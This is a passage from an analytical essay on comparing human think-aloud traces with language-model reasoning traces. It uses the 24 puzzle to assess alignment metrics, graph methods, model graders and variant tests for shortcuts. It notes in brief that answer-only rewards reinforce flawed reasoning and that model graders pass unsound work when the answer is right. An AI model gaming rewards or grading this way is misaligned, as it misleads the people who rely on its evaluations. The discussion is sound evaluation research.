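If a person spoke those two lines, a coder might well fill in the missing subtraction, because people often leave out easy steps. The same coder might take a model's lines literally and conclude that it forgot the 6. Identical traces would then get different codes, and the researcher would report a difference between people and models that the coder had introduced. To prevent this, coders need one rule for both kinds of trace, and ideally they shouldn't know which kind they are reading. Removing filler words and converting the sums to a common notation would make it easier to hide the source of each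 trace.

*Beyond Input Understanding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of mathematical reasoning in several languages, has one such rule. A later calculation that correctly uses the result of an earlier step can count as evidence for that step, even if the trace never states it. The rule works well when the result could only have come from that step. If a trace on this puzzle says "8 × 3 = 24" with no earlier mention of an 8, the solver must have made the 8 somehow. The rule doesn't settle C's case, because a 3 was available from the start.

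### Aligning by similarity

Coding takes work and discards detail, so some methods compare the wording of the steps directly. Tan and colleagues use models' solutions to problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition, and reference solutions from an online mathematics community. They convert each step into a vector and calculate the cosine similarity $s_{uv}$ between step $u$ of the model's trace and step $v$ of the reference. Then they align the two with an adaptation of the Smith–Waterman algorithm, which biologists use to align sequences. If $M_{u,v}$ is the best score for an alignment that ends at those two steps,

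$$M_{u,v} = \max\{0,\; M_{u-1,v-1} + s_{uv},\; M_{u-1,v} - \gamma,\; M_{u,v-1} - \gamma\}$$

The algorithm can pair the two steps and add their similarity to the score, or leave one unpaired and subtract a gap penalty $\gamma$. It can also take the 0, which discards the alignment so far and starts a new one. This makes the alignment local, meaning that it finds the best-matching stretch and ignores the rest. H's false start, for example, would not lower the score.

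The pseudocode in the paper's appendix, however, omits the 0 and works back from the end of both traces. That makes the alignment global, so every step must either be matched to a step in the other trace or incur a gap penalty. Anyone reusing the method should check which version they are running, because people's spoken traces can contain many abandoned attempts, and the global version penalizes each unmatched step.

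Tan and colleagues report the average similarity of the matched pairs and the share of reference steps with a match. Neither number directly includes the model's unmatched steps, so a model could add a page of irrelevant work and still score well.

Similarity scores also make it too easy to pair unrelated steps. The lines "9 − 1 = 8" and "9 ÷ 3 = 3" do different things, but their vectors would probably be fairly close because both are short calculations that begin with a 9. Pairing them raises the total score whenever their similarity is above zero, whereas leaving a gap lowers it, so the algorithm tends to pair steps that have little to do with each other. If every pair of lines from H and a model had a similarity of 0.6, A and B would both average 0.6, but A would cover all of H's steps and B only two-thirds of them. B would then do worse than A only because it is shorter, as happens with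 the coarsest codes.

Tan and colleagues treat a high alignment score as a sign of good reasoning. They collected several solutions to each problem because there can be more than one valid way to solve it. They also acknowledge that even expert solutions leave out the thinking that leads from one step to the next, which think-alouds are meant to capture.

### Requiring the results to match

FinChain's method is stricter because it checks what each step calculates. Its questions cover 58 financial topics, and each comes from a template with a program that computes every intermediate result. Xie and colleagues can therefore compare a model's numbers with the right ones as well as its wording. They multiply two scores for each pair of steps:

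$$g(i,j) = \text{text similarity}(i,j) \times \text{result match}(i,j)$$

The second score is 1 if the results agree to within 5% and 0 otherwise. A pair whose results differ by more than 5% gets an overall score of 0, however similar the wording.

They then align the traces by dynamic time warping, which finds the cheapest path through both sequences in order. Each step has at least one partner, and one step can be the partner of several neighbours in the other trace. The alignment score is

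$$\text{DTWGate} = 1 - \frac{\text{total cost of the path}}{\text{number of pairs on the path}}$$

The overall score, ChainEval, gives this a weight of 0.9 and the correctness of the final answer a weight of 0.1.

The method lets one step match several, which could help with unequal step sizes, but the gate rules out many of these matches. For example, the method can pair the one-line solution (9 − 1) × (6 − 3) = 24 with all three of H's lines, but only the last pairing passes the gate, because H's first two lines give 8 and 3 rather than 24.

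The method also fails to separate A from B. H's productive steps are the reference, and the penalty for a pair is one minus its gated score. H's results are 8, 3 and 24; A's are 3, 4 and 24; and B's are 4 and 24.

- The cheapest path for A pairs the lines in order. The first two pairs fail the gate and the third passes.
- For B, the first line is paired with both of H's first two lines and fails each time. The last line passes.

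A and B end with the same line, 4 × 6 = 24. If its text similarity to H's 8 × 3 = 24 is 0.9, each path has three pairs and a total cost of 2.1, so each gets an alignment score of 0.30. Both reach 24, so each gets 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 = 0.37 overall. (A's first line and H's second both give 3, but using that match means adding another pair that fails, so the path would cost more.)

The 5% tolerance comes from auditing, where small deviations usually count as immaterial. It suits a question about compound interest better than the 24 puzzle, where 23 would count as a match for 24.

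To validate the score, financial experts rated 100 answers from five models to 20 questions. Xie and colleagues then chose the version of ChainEval that correlated best with the ratings of the reasoning. However, the experts' ratings of the reasoning and of the final answers correlated with each other at over 0.94. The sample must have contained few right answers with bad reasoning, so it was a weak test of whether the method would catch a case like B.

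The results also suggest that wording affects the score. Of the 13 models the paper classes as frontier, 11 got 80% to 85% of final answers right and had ChainEval scores of 65 to 68 out of 100. Real errors must account for some of the missing points, but a correct step also loses points if its wording differs from the template. A person's speech would presumably lose more, since "nine take one, eight" is nothing like a template.

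### Search graphs from speech

A and B differ in the numbers each has left after a step. A search graph records these numbers. Each node is a state, meaning the set of numbers still available, and each edge is an operation from one state to another.

| Trace | States in order | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| H | {1, 3, 6, 9} → {1, 3, 15}, back to {1, 3, 6, 9} → {3, 6, 8} → {3, 8} → {24} | 24 |
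| A | {1, 3, 6, 9} → {1, 3, 6} → {4, 6} → {24} | 24 |
| B | {1, 3, 6, 9} → {4, 6, 9} → {9, 24} | 9 and 24 |

The unused 9 shows that B hasn't solved the puzzle, and a researcher can see this without comparing B to H at all.

The states also show that A and B have less in common than their lines suggest. Both write 3 + 1 = 4, but A's 3 comes from dividing 9 by 3, while B's is one of the puzzle's original numbers. After this line, A has 4 and 6 left, and B has 4, 6 and 9.

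This is the only method discussed here that was designed for human think-alouds. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned 640 people to think aloud on puzzles from a pool of 200, and kept 4,947 trials from 541 people. For each trial, a language model received the transcript, the starting numbers, the submitted answer, the time taken and ten worked examples, then wrote a short program that built the graph. The graph can also include subgoals. If someone says "I need 8 times 3", the program draws an edge backwards from 24 to the state {3, 8}.

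Another program checked each graph for errors, such as using a number that wasn't available. If it found any, the language model had up to five attempts to correct them. This catches many coding mistakes, but it could also remove mistakes the reasoner actually made. If someone used the same 3 twice, that error belongs in the trace, but the checker would flag it and the language model might remove it. B's error would remain, because leaving a number unused breaks no rule until the end.

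To check whether the graphs were accurate, two of the researchers coded 50 randomly chosen trials by hand. Wurgaft and colleagues compared the two researchers' graphs with each other and with those of seven language models. The researchers agreed with each other significantly more than any model agreed with them (p < 0.002 in every case). For the best three models, though, the range of disagreement with the researchers overlapped substantially with the range between the researchers themselves. Even when a model's graph differed a lot from a researcher's, it usually captured the path to the solution.

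The researchers describe the agreement as moderate and consider the trade-off worthwhile. The human coders averaged 8 hours and 15 minutes on the 50 trials, so the full set would have taken one person about 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that agreed best with the human coders, coded the full set in under two hours for $74. But both human coders co-wrote the study, so they probably shared assumptions that an outside coder wouldn't have.

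The choice of coder can affect the findings. In Claude's graphs, people solved 65% of trials in which they set one subgoal and 53% of trials in which they set none, which suggests that working backwards helps. In graphs by two other models, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, the subgoal patterns were weaker or not statistically significant. Those two models made many more coding errors, so Claude's result may be more reliable, but a researcher who had used only DeepSeek or only Llama might have reported no effect.

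Search graphs also omit any thought that isn't an operation or a subgoal. Wurgaft and colleagues give the example "There has to be some multiplication here", which may have guided everything that followed.

The dataset is large enough to compare a model with many people instead of only with H. Addition was the most common operation in people's graphs, followed closely by multiplication and subtraction, with division far behind. On puzzles that require division, people succeeded only 20% of the time, and 47% of those who failed never tried division. A's first move, 9 ÷ 3, therefore uses an operation that people choose relatively rarely. People also tended to repeat the same sequences of two or three operations far more than a random searcher would, so a model could share a short sequence with H simply because that sequence is common.

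The graphs aren't restricted to speech, so a model's chain of thought on the same puzzle could go through the same coder and checker. Wurgaft and colleagues didn't try this with any model.

### Distance between graphs

To compare two graphs as wholes, researchers can extend edit distance from lists to graphs. Graph edit distance is the lowest total cost of turning one graph into another by adding, removing or changing nodes and edges:

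$$\text{GED}(G_1, G_2) = \min_{(e_1, \dots, e_k)} \sum_{x=1}^{k} c(e_x)$$

Here $e_1, \dots, e_k$ is a sequence of edits that turns $G_1$ into $G_2$, and $c(e_x)$ is the cost of edit $e_x$. Larger graphs need more edits, so the result has to be adjusted for size. When Wurgaft and colleagues compared coders, they divided the result by the larger number of nodes plus the larger number of edges, $\max(|V_1|,|V_2|) + \max(|E_1|,|E_2|)$.

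Suppose every edit counts as 1, we leave out H's false start, and C really left the 6 unused. C's states are then {1, 3, 6, 9}, {3, 6, 8} and {6, 24}. H's graph has four nodes and three edges, and no model's graph is larger, so the divisor is always 7.

| Model | Edits from H's graph | Distance | Left at the end | Sound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 4 | 0.57 | 6 and 24 | No |
| A | 5 | 0.71 | 24 | Yes |
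| B | 6 | 0.86 | 9 and 24 | No |

This puts A closer to H than B is, because H and A share their final state. But C, which is unsound, is closer still. The sound model, A, therefore falls between two unsound ones, so no cut-off on distance from H could separate it from both, though the leftover numbers do so immediately.

Exact graph edit distance is also slow to compute. Revalor and colleagues note that the work can grow as fast as $m^m$, where $m$ is the number of nodes in the larger graph. They use an approximation that finds the best one-to-one matching of nodes and then of edges, for which the work grows as $m^3$. With ten nodes, $m^m$ is ten billion and $m^3$ is a thousand. However, the two matchings may conflict, so that a step is matched to one step in the other graph while its connections are matched to those of a different step.

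Their graphs record which facts depend on which others, and they use them to compare 20 chains of thought by the same model on the same question. To adjust for size, they divide the cost by the average number of nodes in the two graphs:

$$\text{nGED}(G_i, G_j) = \frac{\text{edit cost}}{(|V_i| + |V_j|)/2}$$

The quotient can exceed 1 because the cost includes edges and the divisor doesn't. They convert it into a similarity and combine it with the similarity between the two conclusions, which counts for 40% of the total, because two chains can have the same structure and reach different conclusions. Including the conclusions can be a drawback when a comparison is meant to look past the answer. B and H both conclude 24, so this part would make B look more like H.

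Another problem with using the method on speech is that people thinking aloud don't state which earlier steps each new step depends on, as the models had to. Asking them to do so would again mean asking them to explain. A coder would have to work out the dependencies instead, and could easily add a connection that the speaker never made.

### Mapping both traces onto a reference solution

Researchers can match each trace to a map of the solution instead of matching traces to each other. Zhang and colleagues developed this approach to study why models do worse at mathematics when they reason in languages such as Swahili, even if the problem is in English. Traces in different languages share few words, so the researchers compare the mathematics in them.

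For each problem, one language model writes five reference solutions, and another turns each one into a graph. The nodes, which Zhang and colleagues call anchors, are pieces of mathematics that a reader can check, such as 16 − 3 − 4 = 9. An edge runs from one anchor to another if the second depends on the first. The model that built the graphs then looks for each anchor in the trace and gives it one of four labels.

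| Label | Meaning | Example for the anchor 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | The trace establishes it correctly | Derives 9 |
| Attempt | The trace gets partway | Writes only 16 − 3 |
| Error | The trace gets an incompatible result | Computes 11 |
| Missing | The trace has no relevant evidence | Nothing about this quantity |

Two scores follow from these labels. Committed anchor recall (CAR) is the share of anchors that the trace establishes:

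$$\text{CAR} = \frac{\text{anchors labelled commit}}{\text{all anchors}}$$

Path monotonic fidelity (PMF) is the share of dependencies for which the trace establishes both anchors, and the earlier one no later than the one that depends on it:

$$\text{PMF} = \frac{\text{edges with both anchors established in order}}{\text{all edges}}$$

A third score measures how often the trace contains harmful moves, such as incorrect arithmetic or using the wrong earlier result. It doesn't count mistakes corrected later in the trace.

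In one of their examples, a Swahili trace starts with 1,000 and correctly calculates that a quarter of it is 250. The next step should take a third of the remaining 750, but the trace omits the remainder and takes a third of 250 instead. The missing anchor lowers CAR, the broken dependency lowers PMF, and the use of the wrong quantity counts as a harmful move.

On the 24 puzzle, a reference graph for A's route would have three anchors (9 ÷ 3 = 3, 3 + 1 = 4 and 4 × 6 = 24) and two dependencies. A gets full marks on both scores. Under lenient labelling, B gets credit for its two lines, with a CAR of 2/3 and a PMF of 1/2. Under stricter labelling, B might get no credit, because its 3 isn't the result of 9 ÷ 3 and its later numbers all depend on that 3. The stricter reading fits Zhang and colleagues' instructions better, since steps are supposed to match in mathematical role as well as in value.

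This method separates A from B only if A's route is among the references. If H's solution were the only reference, A would miss at least the first two anchors and look about as bad as B. Zhang and colleagues therefore use five reference solutions and score each trace against the one it fits best. A computer could list every solution to a 24 puzzle, but this is possible for few other kinds of item.

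The labels seem fairly reliable. In a check of 240 cases, human reviewers judged 97.5% of the anchors and 96.5% of the dependencies valid. The automatic CAR and PMF scores differed by an average of about 0.05 from scores based on the reviewers' labels. Zhang and colleagues still warn against treating the method as a formal proof checker.

The scores also correlate with performance. On problems of medium difficulty, Qwen3-4B had a CAR of 0.78 when it reasoned in English, 0.74 in French and 0.12 in Swahili. Across three Qwen3 models and all the non-English languages, traces with correct answers had an average CAR of 0.91, compared with 0.36 for traces with incorrect answers.

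Zhang and colleagues didn't apply the method to people, but a think-aloud and a chain of thought differ in style much as traces in two languages do. If both were mapped onto the same set of solutions, neither would have to serve as the standard for the other, and the same rule for silent steps would apply to both. The mapping would also discard some of what makes a think-aloud useful. H's 9 + 6 = 15 matches no anchor in any solution, so it would be lost, whereas a search graph keeps it.

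Missing anchors also need careful interpretation. On the hardest problems, traces with correct answers established only 79% of the anchors on average. The other 21% could include steps that the model skipped, took without writing down, or didn't need because it followed a different valid route.

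## What does a point of divergence show?

The divergence point of two aligned traces is the first place where they stop matching. Leaving aside H's false start, H and B diverge at their first lines, where H says 9 − 1 = 8 and B writes 3 + 1 = 4. B's first line is sound, and model A writes the same sum on its way to a sound solution. B's mistake comes at the end, when it answers "yes" because 4 × 6 = 24, even though it hasn't used the 9.

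Most differences between two traces are harmless, so a point of divergence is only a place to start reading. To find the differences that matter, a researcher has to classify each one and check whether the answer depends on it.

### Six kinds of divergence

The table compares six possible model traces with H's solution (9 − 1 = 8, 6 − 3 = 3, 8 × 3 = 24). A step is load-bearing if the final answer depends on it in the argument as written.

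| Kind of divergence | What the model writes | Is "yes" still supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Wording or step size | (9 − 1) × (6 − 3) = 24 | Yes |
| Order | 6 − 3 = 3, 9 − 1 = 8, 8 × 3 = 24 | Yes |
| Another valid method | 9 ÷ 3 = 3, 3 + 1 = 4, 4 × 6 = 24 | Yes |
| Error later repaired | 9 − 1 = 7, no, 8, then the same as H | Yes |
| Error never used | 9 × 3 = 28, too big, then the same as H | Yes |
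| Unsound load-bearing step | 3 + 1 = 4, 4 × 6 = 24, so yes | No |

All six traces end in the correct label, and only the last lacks sound reasoning for it. The unsound step, which B never writes down, is the inference from "three of these numbers make 24" to "these four numbers make 24".

That makes B's flaw easy to miss. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish flaws inside a step, such as a false sum, from flaws in how the steps fit together, such as a missing or redundant step. B's flaw is of the second kind.

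Some changes in the order of steps are harmless. H's two subtractions don't depend on each other, so either can come first. But if a model opened with 8 × 3 = 24 and explained afterwards where the 8 and the 3 came from, graders would disagree about whether the solution was unsound or just badly presented.

A false statement isn't always an error, either. To prove there is no largest whole number, a solver can assume there is one, call it N, and point out that N + 1 is larger. The assumption is false and the proof depends on it, yet the reasoning is sound. A checker that marks each statement true or false would wrongly count the assumption as an error.

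### Finding the load-bearing steps

A researcher can find the steps an answer depends on by working backwards from it, marking the steps it uses, then the steps those use, until only the facts in the question are left. The researcher can ignore any unmarked steps. If a marked step is wrong, the researcher corrects it and checks whether the rest of the argument still leads to the answer.

*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that fails this test. Four coins should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, but one is counterfeit and weighs either too much or too little. The task is to work out how many weighings on a balance it takes to find the counterfeit. The model correctly answers two, but its first weighing puts the 1 and 2 gram coins against the 3 and 5 gram coins. Genuine coins would put 3 grams on one side and 8 on the other, so the balance will normally tilt the same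 way whichever coin is fake.

The model's later deductions all rest on that weighing, and they remain unsound even if it is corrected. A sound solution first weighs 1 and 2 against 3. If they balance, the 5 is fake. If they don't, the 5 is genuine, and the second weighing compares 2 and 3 against it. If those balance, the 1 is fake. Otherwise, the directions of the two tilts together show whether the fake is the 2 or the 3. One weighing can't be enough, because it has only three possible outcomes and there are four coins. The answer "two" is therefore right, but the model's trace contains none of the reasons why.

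Ye and colleagues sampled 2,000 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and, using Claude as the judge, found flawed reasoning in 26.28% of the correct ones. That figure may include flaws that the answer didn't depend on.

They also explain why training can preserve such flaws. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a model reasons validly, and $\varepsilon$ the probability that flawed reasoning reaches the right answer anyway. If valid reasoning always succeeds, then

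$$P(\text{right answer}) = \alpha + \varepsilon(1-\alpha)$$

Training that rewards only right answers also rewards flawed reasoning that happens to reach them. Suppose a model reasons soundly 60% of the time ($\alpha = 0.6$) and its flawed reasoning still reaches the right answer 20% of the time ($\varepsilon = 0.2$). The model is then right 68% of the time, and about 12% of its right answers come from flawed reasoning. On a yes-or-no item, $\varepsilon$ is closer to 0.5 because a guess is right half the time. The same model would then be right 80% of the time, and a quarter of its right answers would come from flawed reasoning.

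### Errors that lead nowhere

Marking dependencies by hand is easy with three lines. But reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before answering, can produce hundreds of steps. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) therefore turns each trace into a graph that records what each step builds on.

A node in the graph is a sentence or part of one that does a single job, such as stating a fact, making a plan, calculating, or commenting on an earlier step. Each edge runs from an earlier node to a later one and has one of 14 labels. The most common label, "infer", links a premise to what the model derives from it. Others link a plan to the step that carries it out, or a claim to a later step that contradicts it. The researchers can follow the edges forward from a mistake to see whether they lead to a final answer.

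Four of the researchers first annotated 31 traces by hand, with two people on each trace. They agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha (which, like kappa, corrects for chance) of 0.89 for the nodes and 0.92 for the edges. Gemini models then annotated 1,260 more traces, which contain 247,700 steps. Five models, three of them reasoning models, produced these traces while working on 30 competition mathematics problems, 198 science questions and 24 debate topics. For the mathematics and science traces, a Gemini model also judged whether each reasoning step was logically correct.

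| Where the reasoning models' errors led | Share of erroneous steps |
|---|---|
| To no final answer | 79.6% |
| To an incorrect final answer | 14.4% |
| To a correct final answer | 6.0% |

Most of the errors were in approaches the model abandoned, much as H abandoned 9 + 6. This is a serious problem for scores that count mistakes. The verified solution rate, for example, would reject a trace in which the model made a mistake, abandoned that approach and then solved the problem correctly.

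Models also often corrected their own steps. In one trace, a model put the molecular weight of a chemical group at 31, then corrected it to 45. Reasoning models checked a recent step an average of 19.1 times per trace and a complete answer 6.1 times. When a model explicitly corrected itself, the original step was right 64% of the time and the replacement 84% of the time. Only 5% of the original steps contributed to a correct final answer, compared with 20% of the replacements.

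The 6.0% is a share of the steps flagged as errors, not the share of correct answers that rest on a mistake. Some of these steps may not be mistakes. In a manual check of 153 flagged errors, 94 were clear errors, 29 were errors to some degree and 30 weren't errors. If a sound step that supports a correct answer is wrongly flagged, it looks the same as an error that led to a correct answer, so false alarms could make up much of the 6.0%.

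The 79.6% depends on how accurate the edges are, because an error looks unused if the annotating model missed its link to the answer. The best model's edges scored 0.65 against graphs that people drew from scratch, using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and spurious edges. The score was 0.87 when a person corrected 30 of the automatic graphs. This is more reassuring, but it may be inflated because people tend to leave a plausible draft alone. The general pattern seems credible, but the exact percentage is not very reliable.

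These edges also describe only the written argument. Lee and colleagues compared them with a causal measure, which hides one step from the model and records how much the model's probabilities for the words of a later step change. The measure predicted the edges better than chance, but not significantly better than linking each step to its nearest neighbours. The written argument can therefore depend on a step that had little influence on what the model wrote next. Whether the step influenced the answer is a question of faithfulness, which the editing tests are needed to answer.

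### Who decides whether a step is sound?

All these counts depend on a person or a model judging the steps, which people find hard when traces are long. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models and had them look for errors in an example trace. Some first checked whether the plan was reasonable. Others looked for key assumptions and results, or for repetition, which they took as a sign that the model was struggling. Several lost track of which premises led to which conclusions once the model started correcting itself and branching off. Participants also relied on web searches and their own knowledge to check claims.

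Chen and colleagues then built a tool that draws the dependencies between steps, and watched 16 people use it. One, a mathematics student, was checking a trace of 97 steps. She went to the final answer, followed its dependencies back and found the source of the error, a subtraction in which the model borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it. Another participant followed a baseball statistic that the model had introduced with "but I'm not sure". Later steps restated it as fact, although the model had found no new evidence. Both readers worked backwards from the answer, so they could ignore most of the trace. Participants rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors, but this rating doesn't measure how many errors they missed.

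Automatic checkers produce many false alarms. Chen and colleagues tested their checker on 13 traces with 1,171 checkable sentences, which a pool of ten people had labelled. It found 80% of the errors, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. GPT-5 with a simple prompt found 66% of the errors, and 43% of the sentences it flagged were wrong.

When the final answer is correct, models also make the opposite mistake and approve bad reasoning. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* by taking mathematics problems with sound solutions and spoiling the reasoning in one of four ways, while keeping the correct answer.

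| Flaw | How the researchers made it | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | Removed a fact from the question that the solution still uses | 258 |
| Shuffled reasoning | Put the steps in random order | 259 |
| Missing reasoning | Removed an essential step | 228 |
| Circular reasoning | Had a model assert the answer in grand language without deriving it | 256 |

Nine models graded the 1,001 solutions from 0 to 3, with 3 reserved for flawless work. Each model could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems itself. The models gave full marks to over 90% of the sound solutions and to fewer than 3% of those with both bad reasoning and a wrong answer. But when bad reasoning came with a correct answer, the share that got full marks ranged from 16.6% with Claude Fable 5 to 74.8% with the older o1, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 21.1% and GPT-5 at 48.4%.

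Sun and colleagues describe two ways the graders failed. In one, the grader solves the problem itself and approves the solution because the answers match. One item is about how much of a 52-hour show Jake has left to watch on Friday, and the shuffled solution uses totals before calculating them. GPT-5.4 recalculated every value, confirmed the answer of 19 hours, called the order "not ideal" and gave full marks.

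In the other, the grader flags the flaw but excuses it. Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution calculates that 40 miles remain after the first stop, then states that he rode 25 miles between stops without showing the subtraction of 15. DeepSeek-R1 identified the missing step, concluded that the student must have done it "internally" and gave full marks.

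Neither grade is absurd, because Jake's solution contains every step it needs and people often leave out a subtraction as easy as Henry's. But Sun and colleagues had told the models to mark such work down, and included an example in which a jumbled solution got 1 out of 3. The models therefore failed to apply the instructions, which is a lesser fault than being unable to recognise bad logic. They mostly caught circular reasoning, a much less debatable flaw, and did worst on missing steps, so the headline percentages include both clear failures and arguable ones.

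Sun and colleagues provide better evidence that the correct answer was swaying the graders. For each of four open models, they took flawed solutions that the model had wrongly accepted and added 1 to the final number, changing nothing else. The verdict flipped in 50.5% to 87.3% of cases, depending on the model. Both versions had the same flawed reasoning, so a grader checking the steps would have rejected both. Replacing the model's internal activations for the answer, without changing the text, had a similar effect (52.2% to 85.6%).

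People graded better than most of the models. In a study by Sun and colleagues, 195 adults solved and graded problems. They judged 74.5% of the flawed solutions correctly, close to the 80.8% of problems they solved. Like the models, they were close to chance on missing steps. However, the adults worked on grade-school problems, while the models' overall scores include harder problems, which the models graded less accurately, so some of the gap comes from the difference in problems.

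Training a model to check steps doesn't remove the problem. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model, is trained to score each step of a solution. It caught 93.8% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of those with correct answers. Telling a grader the correct answer in advance doesn't help either. When Ling and colleagues tried this with four models on three kinds of flawed step, it made no significant difference in 11 of the 12 comparisons.

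These results matter for the earlier counts because both relied on model judges. Missed flaws would make the 26.28% and the 6.0% too low, and false alarms would make them too high. ReasoningFlow's judge was given only the question and the steps within two links of the one it was judging. This hid the final answer in most cases, which should have reduced the answer's influence on the judgment. A study that uses human or model graders can estimate both kinds of mistake by including some solutions with known flaws and some known to be sound.

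### From an unsound step to a shortcut

B's last step is unsound and its answer depends on it. It is tempting to conclude that B uses a shortcut, such as saying "yes" whenever some of the numbers make 24. The full argument needs five premises:

1. B's trace contains an unsound step.
2. In the argument as written, the answer depends on that step.
3. The trace is faithful here, so the step reflects what produced the answer.
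4. B follows the same rule on other items.
5. On some of those items, the rule gives the wrong label.

Reading the trace can establish the first two premises, and editing the trace can test whether it is faithful. Arithmetic settles the last premise. People tend to leave out the premise that B follows the same rule on other items. A shortcut is a rule, so a trace from one item can't show that B has one. B may have overlooked the 9 just this once and would use every number in the next 50 puzzles. It may also have misread "each used once" as "each used at most once", in which case it solved a different puzzle correctly and a clearer instruction would fix the problem.

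If the step is merely unusual, the argument fails at its first premise. A's division by 3 is unusual among people but sound. Rarity can still be a useful clue to errors. To improve models' reasoning, Ling and colleagues generate five traces for each problem and discard steps whose vocabulary is unusual for the group, expecting correct steps to recur and mistakes to vary. Their method raised accuracy on logic and mathematics problems, but it could discard an original solution that appeared in only one trace, and it would keep a shortcut that all five shared.

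A sound trace doesn't rule out a shortcut either, since a model may be writing out a flawless solution from memory.

### Items that separate the rules

To test whether B follows the suspected rule, a researcher needs a variant, an altered item on which the shortcut and the sound method give different labels. The numbers 1, 3, 6 and 100 can't make 24, so the correct answer is "no", but the shortcut gives "yes" because 1, 3 and 6 can make 24 without the 100.

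| Numbers | Correct label | Label from B's procedure | Separates the two? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 6, 9 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1, 2, 3, 6 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | No | No | No |
| 1, 3, 6, 100 | No | Yes | Yes |

Most changes to the puzzle are useless for this purpose. For instance, replacing the 9 with a 2 leaves a puzzle that both methods get right, since 6 × (3 + 2 − 1) = 24.

A guesser gets one discriminating variant right half the time, so the test needs several. With ten, a guesser has about one chance in a thousand of getting them all right. The test also needs solvable puzzles that look similar, or a model could pass by saying "no" whenever a puzzle contains a large number. The numbers 1, 1, 3 and 100 make a good control, because 100 ÷ (1 + 3) − 1 = 24.

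*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses controls of this kind. For each problem, the researchers made one version with different numbers, which should change the answer, and one paraphrase, which should not. They then checked the versions with Gemini-2.5-Flash, which usually repeated its original answer on fewer than 10% of the problems with new numbers, but often on more than 95% of the paraphrases. Without such a check, a researcher could mistake the effect of a badly written variant for a weakness in the model.

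The variant also has to suit the suspected shortcut. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish a model that has seen the exact test questions from one that has seen thousands of questions of the same type. The first may have memorised an answer, which changing the numbers would expose. The second may have learned a routine that works with any numbers, so the variant would have to be a problem that looks familiar but needs a different method.

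Changing names and numbers now has little effect on some models' accuracy. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the original and modified versions of 1,000 grade-school problems. Its accuracy with a chain of thought fell by 1.3 percentage points, and 1.8% of the problems went from a right answer to a wrong one. This is good evidence that the model wasn't reciting memorised answers to these problems, but it doesn't rule out a routine that happens to work on both versions.

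*MATH-Perturb* (2025) comes closer to the 1, 3, 6, 100 test. The researchers altered 279 problems from the hardest level of a standard mathematics test in two ways. Simple changes served as a control, and hard changes could make the original technique unsuitable. Every model did worse on the hard versions, and many of the errors came from applying a memorised technique without checking whether it still fitted. Showing a model the original problem and its solution could make this worse. These errors directly support the premise that a rule carries over to other items. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the results are weak evidence of how often the leading models of late 2026 make such errors.

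*Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) removes the question from a word problem, leaving only the facts. Some models still give the original answer, by exactly the same steps. The researchers see this as a sign of memorisation. It may be, but a person who reads that Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks could also guess the question. A fairer test would use facts that fit several questions equally well.

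Failing a variant doesn't prove that a model used a shortcut on the original either, because the variant may simply be harder. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) examines advanced problems that models solved in their original form but failed in a variant. The researchers gave the models the opening of an expert's solution and asked them to try again. On variants that changed only the surface of the problem, 90 attempts succeeded only with the expert's opening, and 28 succeeded only without it. The opening of the model's own earlier solution, translated into the variant's terms, made no significant difference. On variants that changed the mathematics, even the expert's opening had no significant effect. So at least some of the failures on surface variants came from not finding a workable plan, which can happen even if the model used no shortcut on the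 original.

Graded variants can help tell these explanations apart. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) takes 100 grade-school problems and alters each in seven ways at five levels, recording how the models fail as well as how often. If the changes simply make a puzzle harder, errors should become more frequent and varied as the changes grow. A shortcut like B's should produce the same wrong answer every time the fourth number can't be used, however small the change. People should attempt the same variants, because someone working quickly might also see 1, 3 and 6, make 24 and forget the 100.

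## How often do correct answers to abstract puzzles rest on unintended rules?

Puzzles that ask solvers to discover a rule leave more room for shortcuts than the 24 puzzle, whose rules are known from the start. A well-known set is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later renamed ARC-AGI-1), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. Several rules can fit so few examples, so a solver may get the new grid right with a rule the designer didn't intend.

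ConceptARC is a simpler set from 2023, with ten puzzles for each of 16 basic concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each puzzle has three test grids, which makes 480 items. The three items from a puzzle share the same examples and intended rule, so the set tests 160 rules.

### Classing the rules

Beger and colleagues used ConceptARC to compare people's rules with those of three reasoning models from 2025: o3 (OpenAI), Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) and Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic). For each item, a model had to produce an output grid and state its rule in words. A grid counted as correct only if every cell matched the solution. The human answers came from the original 2023 study, in which online participants drew the grids and described their rules.

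The researchers classed a rule as correct-intended if it fitted the examples and captured the designers' concept, correct-unintended if it fitted the examples without capturing that concept, and incorrect if it didn't fit the examples. One puzzle, in which the solver should remove the top and bottom objects, produced rules of all three classes.

| Solver | Stated rule, in short | Class |
|---|---|---|
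| A person | Remove the top object and the bottom object | Correct-intended |
| Claude | Remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions | Correct-intended |
| Gemini | Sort the shapes by size, then by colour number, and remove the first two | Correct-unintended |
| o3 | Remove every object of the smallest size | Incorrect |

"Correct" here refers only to the examples. Gemini's rule fits all of them, yet its test grid was wrong.

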